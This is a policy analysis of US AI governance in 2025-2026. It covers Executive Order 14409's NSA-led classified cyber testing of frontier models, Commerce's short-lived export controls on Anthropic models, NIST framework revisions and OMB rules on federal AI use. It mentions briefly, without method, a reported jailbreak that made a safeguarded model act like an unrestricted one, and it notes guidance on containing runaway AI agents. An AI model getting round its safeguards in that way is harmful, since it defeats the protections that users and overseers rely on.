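CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) dates that delay to May. He signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. In its opening section he still credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

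Much of the order deals with the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the new models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies that would find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. He provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

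### How the order works

Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a six-part system.

1. **A secret test.** The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. **A threshold.** They determine the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
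3. **A question from the developer.** A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition.
4. **Early access.** A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality and intellectual property.
5. **Trusted partners.** The company and the government together choose who else gets the model early, partly in order to protect critical infrastructure.
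6. **No licences.** Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. A developer that followed every step could give a model to the government first, then to selected banks and utilities, and only later to everyone else. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still meet the terms.

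Trump did not say what should happen if the testers find something alarming. Under section 3, officials can discuss the problem with the developer and help choose the first users, but they cannot delay the release. The reporting duty in the Biden order did not let officials delay a release either.

The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA director decides. The sentence giving the director the decision comes directly after the clause on setting the threshold, so "such a determination" might mean the threshold or each decision about a particular model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as the final decision on each model.

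Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though most of the system is voluntary. That seems partly right, since the agencies have to build their benchmarks even if no company cooperates, and they could run them on any model the public can buy. But they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it.

The other agencies must consult the director of NIST while they design the system, but the NSA director is not required to consult him before making a determination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the choice of an intelligence agency to lead, instead of a civilian one such as NIST, as significant. It also calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. That overlooks the institute's agreements with five developers, the latest of which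 the Commerce Department had announced a month earlier.

### The two orders side by side

The Congressional Research Service found that "certain tasks" in the June order resemble tasks in the Biden order, but it did not say which ones. Benchmarks are one clear case, since Biden had also asked NIST for tests of harmful capabilities, including cyber capabilities. Both presidents also wanted the government to learn about powerful models early, and the table compares their approaches.

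| | Biden order, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, with a published threshold for training compute in the interim | Advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Compulsion | Developers had to report their plans and test results | Developers may offer access to their models |
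| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events through software, models that copy themselves | Cyber capabilities only |
| Who tests | Developers, and the institute if they agreed | Government agencies, with the NSA's director making the final determination |
| Who sees the results | The Commerce Department, which generally had to keep them confidential | The agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

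Biden's order compelled companies more strongly, but the Commerce Department would have read only what they wrote about their own tests. Officials could learn more under Trump's June order, because government testers examine the model itself if the company allows it.

Biden also wanted to hear about a model earlier, when a company was planning to train it. Trump's 30-day period comes when the developer has a finished product and probably a launch date, and acting on a serious finding would be expensive. A company can ask about a model before then, but it doesn't have to.

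Analysts at the Congressional Research Service see a shift from AI safety, such as efforts to make models follow human values, to AI security. But they think the order broadly continues a federal approach based on voluntary evaluations, industry partnerships and agencies' existing powers. They warn that the system will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly or if the review is too short.

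### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took stronger action against a developer than Biden ever had. On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, earlier that month.

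Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after another company, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported what it said was a jailbreak that could make Fable perform like the unrestricted Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. In a letter seen by Reuters (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

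Commerce regularly sends companies private letters that impose export licences, usually for sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Anthropic directive was broader than any before it because it covered every foreigner everywhere. The directive was also hard to reconcile with Commerce's May 2025 announcement that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the department said stifled innovation.

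The legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two main problems:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Biden's Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights.
- Lutnick treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked it.

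A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models, which left the courts little to decide.

The letter matters for the comparison because Trump had just ruled out licensing. However, he had ruled it out only for section 3 of his order, and a later clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which fairly describes preclearance.

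In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Lutnick noted in his letter of 30 June (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request and apparently without any formal order. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

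Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already suing the Defense Department for labeling it a supply-chain risk. The request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about cyber capabilities, although only Anthropic received a binding order. Either way, developers deciding that summer whether to volunteer a model for review knew that Commerce might issue a similar order if officials distrusted the model.

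### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary system. Three days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the open questions: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether participation was really voluntary. On 3 August the White House declared the framework final but, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, did not publish the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

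CBS News reported that officials had still not published it by September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place, so what outsiders know about participation comes from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, and called the process "productive". His remark shows that at least one major developer used the system within about a month, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

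The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law on these issues. The secrecy of the benchmarks does not justify withholding the terms of the arrangement, such as the length of access or the rules on confidentiality, because publishing those terms would not reveal the benchmarks.

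In late September Trump turned to the companies' own checks with the Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described this as an apparent move "in the other direction" from the June order. The Accord did not cancel the order, and a company can have both a government review and a private auditor. But officials soon set public deadlines for the companies' own checks. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

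### Who checks the NSA

Critics of the June order mostly accept that the government should test models, but object to how much the order leaves to one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody with relevant expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmarks. The second is fair, since all the officials involved belong to the executive branch.

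The NSA could set the threshold too high and miss a dangerous model, or set it too low and make developers lose weeks on models that pose little danger. Ropes & Gray adds that a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that officials will not have to seek public comment on the criteria, although they often do so for federal standards. The firm also expects foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to a US intelligence agency.

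The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret, as CAISI did with PortBench. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which weaknesses the government knows about. Trump also allowed the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, which offers a limited check.

The federation proposes to keep the secrecy but have research centres that work under long-term government contracts, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the evaluation standards. Officials with security clearances would still make the decision. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably spot technical errors but might be less willing to challenge the NSA's judgement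 in public.

A trusted partner that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems first, and may also gain a commercial advantage. Trump set no criteria for choosing these partners. The federation wants NIST to publish some, which would give the civilian agency back a role that does not require it to see secret tests.

### An old policy resumed, or a new one forced by events?

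The June order can be read as delayed continuity. In this reading, Trump cancelled the Biden order, kept NSM-25 for 16 months while rarely mentioning it by name, and then returned to government testing once the danger became obvious. The order can also be read as a new policy that officials had to invent in response to Mythos, and that resembles Biden's mostly because both address the same subject.

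If officials had been resuming the old policy, they would probably have kept its list of risks and its division of work. They did keep one part of it. Biden had told the NSA to develop classified tests of how well models can assist cyberattacks, and Trump asked for classified benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing. The agencies announced the new framework only 62 days after the order, which would have been difficult if the NSA had started from nothing. How much the NSA had built under NSM-25 is not public.

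The rest of the order fits the second account better. It covers only the danger that had been in the news, and it puts the Treasury, which had no testing role in NSM-25, first among the agencies in charge. It also departs from the July 2025 plan, which wanted NIST to lead evaluations across the whole range of weapons risks. The order reduces NIST to an adviser on a system for one of those risks. A government carrying out its own plan would have had little reason to make that change.

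Trump's reluctance also suggests improvisation. He called off the first signing because he feared the order would slow the industry, then signed it a few weeks later with an explicit ban on licensing. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days after that looks even more like improvisation, because it used an export law to address a weakness in a product's safeguards.

Continuity is much clearer in the agencies' work than in the order. The institute kept testing models under its own agreements. It wrote its October guidance on AI agents with CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST described the guidance as progress on the plan, according to ExecutiveGov. Biden had given the institute and the NSA's center related testing duties in NSM-25, and they were still working together four months after Trump cancelled that memorandum.

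They had no comparable public instruction for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Since 5 June 2026, testing commercial models for those risks has rested on the plan's recommendation, the institute's voluntary agreements and whatever Trump may have put in a classified annex.

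## Technical standards and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that develop, buy or adapt AI systems. Only a few of them build models that might help someone make a nerve agent. Far more, such as banks, hospitals and employers, need ways to judge whether the systems they use work and whom they could harm. In the July 2025 plan, Trump's advisers recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework.

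### How the framework works

Revoking the Biden order did not affect the framework, which NIST had written at Congress's direction after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

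The core consists of four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short description of something a careful organisation would have done. An employer that wants software to rank job applicants might use the functions like this:

1. *Govern:* Managers decide who is responsible for AI risks, list the AI systems in use, train staff and plan how to retire a system safely. This work continues throughout the other three functions.
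2. *Map:* The team writes down what the software is for, whom it could affect and what it cannot do, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
3. *Measure:* Testers try the software in conditions similar to those in which the employer will use it, and record any risks they could not measure.
4. *Manage:* Managers rank the risks, decide whether to deploy the software, monitor it and switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

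To judge whether a system is trustworthy, testers check that it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. NIST admitted that experts did not agree on how to measure many of these qualities, and that people can game a metric once they know it.

Most of the framework is advice about process, but NIST also wrote that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation responsible can manage them, and Trump's advisers did not ask NIST to remove that sentence.

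### What the Biden order added

NIST published the framework's supplement on generative AI on 26 July 2024, the last day of Biden's deadline. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), shares its main title with the original framework but is usually called the generative AI profile. A profile applies the framework's four functions to one technology or setting.

NIST's generative AI profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, false answers stated confidently, leaks of personal data, hacking, bias, and sexual abuse imagery. NIST's suggested actions mostly concern governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents.

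NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Lutnick's later focus on "demonstrable risks" was therefore less of a break than it looks, at least for NIST's written guidance.

The AI Safety Institute also wrote guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Trump took office. The guidance advised developers to estimate how people might misuse a model before building it, protect its weights from theft, test it for dangerous abilities, and release it only once they had the risk under control. It was still a draft when the presidency changed, so its completion depended on whether officials wanted to finish it, while companies could keep using the completed profile regardless.

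### What the deletions would change

Trump's advisers recommended that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Two of the three terms do not appear in the body of the 2023 framework. The table shows where NIST addressed each subject.

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2024 generative AI profile |
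|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Word absent from the body text | A section on "information integrity" covers accidental and deliberate falsehoods |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The heading of category Govern 3, subcategories Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2, and a list of experts in an appendix | A section on harmful bias |
| Climate change | Phrase absent from the body text; Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact | A section on environmental impacts, including carbon emissions |

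Removing only the diversity language from the AI Risk Management Framework would be a small edit, changing two of the 72 subcategories, one heading and a few lines elsewhere. In Govern 3, NIST describes an organisation in which "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized". In Govern 3.1 a diverse team informs decisions about risk, and in Map 1.2 the people who study how a system will work in practice "reflect demographic diversity".

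All of these passages are about who does the work. NIST included them because it thought a varied team would discuss its assumptions more openly and notice more problems. Deleting them would remove advice on how to find harms but leave those harms on the list of things to measure.

A broader edit would remove items from the list itself. In Measure 2.11, NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, and elsewhere explains fairness partly as a concern for "equality and equity". An official could treat this as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, and environmental impact as a reference to climate change. The employer in the earlier example would then have no prompt to check whether its software marks down women or older applicants.

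NIST could give technical reasons for keeping Measure 2.11. The AI Risk Management Framework distinguishes three types of bias: systemic bias in institutions and data, statistical bias from unrepresentative samples, and errors in how people interpret a system's output. It states that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. A model that gives worse answers about one group because it was trained on too little data about that group is less accurate, and Trump's advisers wanted accurate models.

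The recommendation on misinformation is harder to interpret. Officials may have meant it to cover the profile, which belongs to the same family of documents. The profile warns of false content at scale and cites a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a brief fall in the stock market. Applying the deletions there would remove a risk with a documented example. Yet in 2025 the testing institute also scored Chinese models on Communist Party talking points, so Trump's officials were still measuring one type of false information while asking NIST to delete references to misinformation.

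### A revision still in progress

In August 2026, 13 months after the plan, NIST had not yet replaced the framework. In a notice above the *Executive Summary* (2023) on its website, NIST repeated the instruction to delete the three subjects and said that a revised version was "in progress". It described the task as a revision of version 1.0, the 2023 framework, and did not mention the profile.

The old summary remained below the notice, including its warning that AI systems without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". The generative AI profile also stayed available. In June 2026, NIST still recommended it on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page as a way to identify the risks of generative AI, although the profile's introduction credits Biden's revoked order.

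NIST expected to formally review the AI Risk Management Framework with outside experts by 2028, and it set up version numbers for minor revisions (1.1) and major ones (2.0). It also promised to update the framework through an open process based on consensus. A White House instruction to delete particular subjects fits that promise poorly, even if NIST consults the public on the new wording.

The delay has kept the older advice in use, but it does not show that NIST resisted the change. The agency had many other documents to write and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had lost staff and money.

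### The consortium, line by line

NIST set up its consortium of outside organisations alongside the AI Safety Institute and described the consortium's purpose in the 2024 profile. A year later, Trump's advisers asked the Commerce Department to convene the same group under a different name, and gave their own description of its purpose.

| | NIST, July 2024 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
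| Origin of the task | "efforts set in motion by the E.O." | A recommendation to the Commerce Department |
| Work | "build the science necessary" | "collaborative establishment of new measurement science" |
| Qualities wanted | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "proven, scalable, and interoperable" |
| What should have those qualities | The development and use of AI | Techniques and metrics |
| Aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | "to promote the development of AI" |

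Members do nearly the same work in both versions, developing ways to measure AI. In 2024 the AI itself was supposed to be safe and trustworthy, whereas in 2025 the advisers wanted good measurement methods because these would help the industry grow.

The consortium's next steps fit the older sentence at least as well as the newer one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST planned a new Task Group 8, in which organisations that build or evaluate highly capable agents would discuss how to monitor and contain those agents. By October 2026 the group had commented on the new guidance for AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST had renamed the consortium the NIST SI Consortium.

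That guidance overlaps with the 2023 framework. Under the manage function, NIST had already asked organisations to recover from unforeseen risks, switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and report incidents. In 2026, NIST and its partner agencies advised developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, and confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work.

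The two documents differ on whom organisations should inform. In 2023 NIST wanted them to inform the people involved with a system, "including affected communities", while the steps recommended in 2026 included notifying the government. This is partly because the newer practices cover agents during training and evaluation, before the public uses them.

### What NIST has published since the plan

NIST and the testing institute kept producing guidance after July 2025, most of it in draft.

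| Date | Publication or programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping AI-enabled attacks |
| April 2026 | Concept note for a new framework profile | Trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure |
| July 2026 | AI Technology Evaluation | Testing models on data that developers have not seen |
| July 2026 | First "zero draft" standard | Public documentation of AI systems |
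| August 2026 | Draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework | How organisations can design their own evaluations |
| October 2026 | Ten voluntary practices, with the NSA and CISA | Incidents involving AI agents in training and evaluation |

Several of these documents develop ideas from the 2023 framework, including test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which NIST wanted organisations to do at every stage of a system's life. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own goals instead of using one standard test. The method also suits the plan's call for agencies to evaluate AI for their own "distinct missions". ANSI reported that NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

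The AI Technology Evaluation addresses the gaming of benchmarks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected fields on exclusive data, much as CAISI had done with its private PortBench test.

A zero draft is a faster way to start a standard. NIST gathers suggestions, writes an early text, takes more comments and then plans to give the result to a private standards organisation. It chose public documentation of AI systems as the subject of its first zero draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Transparency was one of the seven qualities in the 2023 framework, so the subject would have suited Biden's NIST just as well.

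The testing institute also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned web guide to the generative AI profile, treats this as the first sign that NIST would write guidance for agents, and notes that the agency had not announced a profile for them. The guide mislabels several sections of the profile, so it is weak evidence on details. NIST did write about agents later that year, and MeriTalk reported that the agency was planning separate guidance on incidents involving them, following a workshop with more than 400 participants.

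NIST was also considering changing its general guide on responding to computer incidents. One part of the change would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. Because the second part would include accidents with no attacker, it would go beyond the national-security risks that Trump's officials usually emphasise.

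### Undisturbed work or missing harms?

The case for continuity is stronger in technical standards than in most other areas of the policy. The framework is still available, NIST is writing new profiles for it, and the consortium still meets under its third name. Industry also wanted continuity. According to IAPP, many of the organisations that commented on the plan before its publication called the framework a workable American standard and wanted to keep it. Some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator. Trump's advisers relied heavily on NIST in the final text despite cuts to its staff and budget.

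The Federation of American Scientists objected to the deletions in its response to the plan, under the heading "Failing to Address Bias in AI Systems". Such critics can point out that a voluntary framework works mainly by suggesting what to look for. A large company with its own specialists might test for bias anyway, but a small employer that follows the document step by step may check only what it lists. Removing an item could therefore affect inexperienced users more, and they are the ones who most need NIST's help.

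NIST had deleted nothing from the published framework by August 2026, so the critics' fear had not come true. It could still delete material in the revision, and whether the critics were right will depend largely on whether NIST makes a literal edit or a broad one. If NIST keeps Measure 2.11, the main test for bias will remain even if it removes the advice on diverse teams.

The new publications partly support the critics. They cover security, evaluation methods, documentation and incidents, and none is explicitly about bias, false information or environmental impact. Under Biden, NIST gave each of those three subjects a section in its generative AI profile. Under Trump, NIST can let them go out of date without deleting anything if it updates its guidance on hacking and runaway agents every few months and leaves the sections on bias as they were in 2024. The profile's evidence on bias already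 comes from older image generators, which showed too few women when users asked for pictures of judges and chief executives. An employer choosing software in late 2026 would find much newer NIST advice on controlling AI agents than on whether they treat job applicants fairly.

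## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies that use AI to hire staff or decide claims have to follow OMB's memoranda, whereas NIST's advice on biased software is voluntary for private employers. On 3 April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it, with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

An early Brookings article states its conclusion in its title, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memoranda on use passage by passage and also found the continuity more striking than the differences. Sorelle Friedler worked in Biden's White House and contributed to M-24-10, so she had some reason to look for signs that it had survived. But the article quotes the texts side by side, so readers can check the comparison.

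### Why so much survived

The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 had both required OMB to write this guidance. The 2022 act also required OMB to draw on Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed near the end of his first term and which neither president has revoked. Trump's revocation of the Biden order therefore cancelled only one of OMB's instructions to write rules.

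Trump's 2020 order also created the public inventories of agencies' AI uses. The 2022 act wrote them into law, and Trump's officials later kept them.

Some of the people were also the same. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy when the new memoranda came out, had worked on AI policy in the White House under both Trump and Biden. OMB had already taken public comments on M-24-10, as the 2020 act requires, and officials may not have wanted to repeat that work.

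Friedler and Selbst put more weight on a practical reason. In 2024 agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI, including one that detects invasive bullfrogs and another that estimates veterans' risk of suicide. A president's general principles are too vague to tell the people running those systems what to do, and OMB can't write a separate rule for each one. OMB needs something in between, which Friedler and Selbst call an "intermediate instrument".

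Trump's officials needed a memorandum, but it did not have to look so much like Biden's. Canada handles the same problem with a questionnaire that gives each system a risk score, which a department can lower by adding safeguards. Trump's OMB could have copied that model but kept Biden's method of requiring a fixed list of safeguards for every risky use.

### The two sets of rules

The table compares the main rules in OMB's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with those in M-25-21, which the public AGORA database reproduces as *Memo 25-21* (2025).

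| Rule | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency, within 60 days | Every agency, within 60 days |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year, except for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | The same |
| AI that needs safeguards | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
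| If the agency misses the deadline | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides and tells OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Pilot projects | No exemption in real-world use | Exempt if small, short and approved by the chief AI officer |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
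| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Pilots only, when possible |

The safeguards start with an impact assessment, in which the agency writes down what the AI is for, what data it uses and whom it could harm. The agency then tests the system, and someone who did not help build it reviews the assessment. Once the system is running, staff monitor it, train the people who operate it, and take feedback from the public. Both memoranda include all of these steps and the rule that an agency has to stop using AI that fails them. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems.

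The new memoranda kept the Biden-era power to waive a safeguard almost word for word. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Biden's officials had allowed waivers on the same two grounds, although the National Law Review listed waivers among the key differences in the new memoranda.

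Trump's OMB kept the title of chief AI officer but changed the duties. Under Biden, they included promoting equity and inclusion and managing a programme to find AI risks. The Trump list begins with promoting "responsible AI innovation and adoption", and OMB tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a particular use. The official who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment, which makes a named person accountable, though that person may be fairly junior.

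### From two categories to one

Biden's OMB had one category for AI that could endanger life, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets, and another for AI that affected people's rights, opportunities or access to services. For the second category, agencies had to apply extra safeguards against discrimination and give the people affected a way to challenge the results.

Trump's OMB merged the Biden-era categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, access to services, health, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. The definition no longer lists effects on the environment. Friedler and Selbst judge that it covers largely the same range of systems, and they compare the single category to the "high-risk" one in the European Union's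 AI Act. To them, the merger looks like a move from protecting individuals' rights towards managing overall risk.

Both memoranda also list uses that officials must presume to be risky. Trump's OMB kept law enforcement, immigration, medical care, federal employment and public benefits on the list. It removed election security, systems that try to read emotions, systems that advise on child custody, and a long entry on education that covered admissions and detecting cheating. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to any removed use that meets the general definition, but they have to identify those uses themselves.

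Agencies can also now more easily decide that a use on the list is not risky. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

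### How discrimination is treated

Biden's OMB told agencies to check whether a system worked noticeably worse for some demographic groups, and whether it used information such as an address as a stand-in for race or age. Agencies then had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. An agency could therefore have to reduce a disparity even if it was legal.

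M-25-21 does not use the words "equity" or "bias", but it requires agencies to look for harmful effects, including those that may violate civil rights law, and apply "appropriate mitigations". Their impact assessments must still describe any data on legally protected groups and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination.

Some of the changes to the memorandum may be ordinary editing. Trump's OMB cut it from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and merging the categories made some passages redundant. Friedler and Selbst reject that explanation for the changes on discrimination, because the new text consistently limits the problem to discrimination that is already illegal. They are less sure about other cuts. Where agencies could not measure the benefits of AI, Biden's OMB wanted them to show that it suited a task better than the alternatives, whereas Trump's OMB asks for a comparison with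 existing processes. That change may lower the standard, or it may only shorten the wording.

Later in April 2025, Trump also narrowed what the government treats as illegal discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more than others without a good enough reason. In Executive Order 14281, Trump declared that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law, and that disparate impact matters much more than disparate treatment for algorithms. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still reject one group far more often than another.

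### A model that flags benefit fraud

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to flag suspicious claims, and staff usually suspend payments on the claims it flags. Officials would apply the two sets of rules to that system roughly as follows.

1. **Deciding whether the rules apply.** Detecting fraud in government services is on both lists of presumed risky uses. Biden's presumption applied if the model would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, and Trump's applies if it is "a principal basis" for the decision. This model meets both tests. If investigators treated the flag as one clue among several, an official could argue more easily under Trump's wording that the presumption did not apply.
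2. **Trying it out.** Under M-25-21, the agency could first run the model in one region as a pilot, with the chief AI officer's approval, and apply the safeguards only "where practicable". People in a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", but a fraud check that suspects could opt out of would be useless. Biden's OMB encouraged pilots too, but as the last stage of testing and with the safeguards in place.
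3. **Testing.** Suppose the tests show that the model wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants in one group and 3% in another. If each group has 10,000 honest claimants, that means 100 wrongly flagged people in the first and 300 in the second. Under Biden's rules the agency had to look for this gap and reduce it if it amounted to harmful bias. Under Trump's, it has to look for effects that may break civil rights law, and an official who accepts Trump's view of disparate impact could decide that this one does not.
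4. **Suspending a payment.** Biden's OMB required the agency to tell the claimant that AI had contributed, how to contact the agency and, where one existed, about the right to appeal. It named "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The agency could delay the notice during an active investigation. Trump's OMB dropped this duty. Other laws often require an agency to send a letter when it cuts off benefits, but the letter need not mention a model.
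5. **Appealing.** The claimant could ask for a human review under either memorandum. Under the newer one, the claimant might never learn that a model was involved, and so might not think to challenge it.
6. **Opting out.** Nothing changed here. Biden's OMB had already exempted systems used solely to detect fraud from the right to choose a human.
7. **Checking it later.** Biden's OMB wanted a human review at least once a year and specific monitoring for discrimination. Trump's wants "periodic" reviews "where feasible". Under both, the agency has to stop using the model if it can't bring the risks under control.

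In this case the claimant loses the notice and some of the protection against a biased model. The agency's duties to assess, test and monitor the model are mostly the same, except during a pilot.

### The deadline of April 2026

Biden's deadline for the safeguards passed seven weeks before Trump took office. Trump's OMB then replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the original deadline. Under Biden's rules, even an agency with the longest extension would have had to comply by December 2025.

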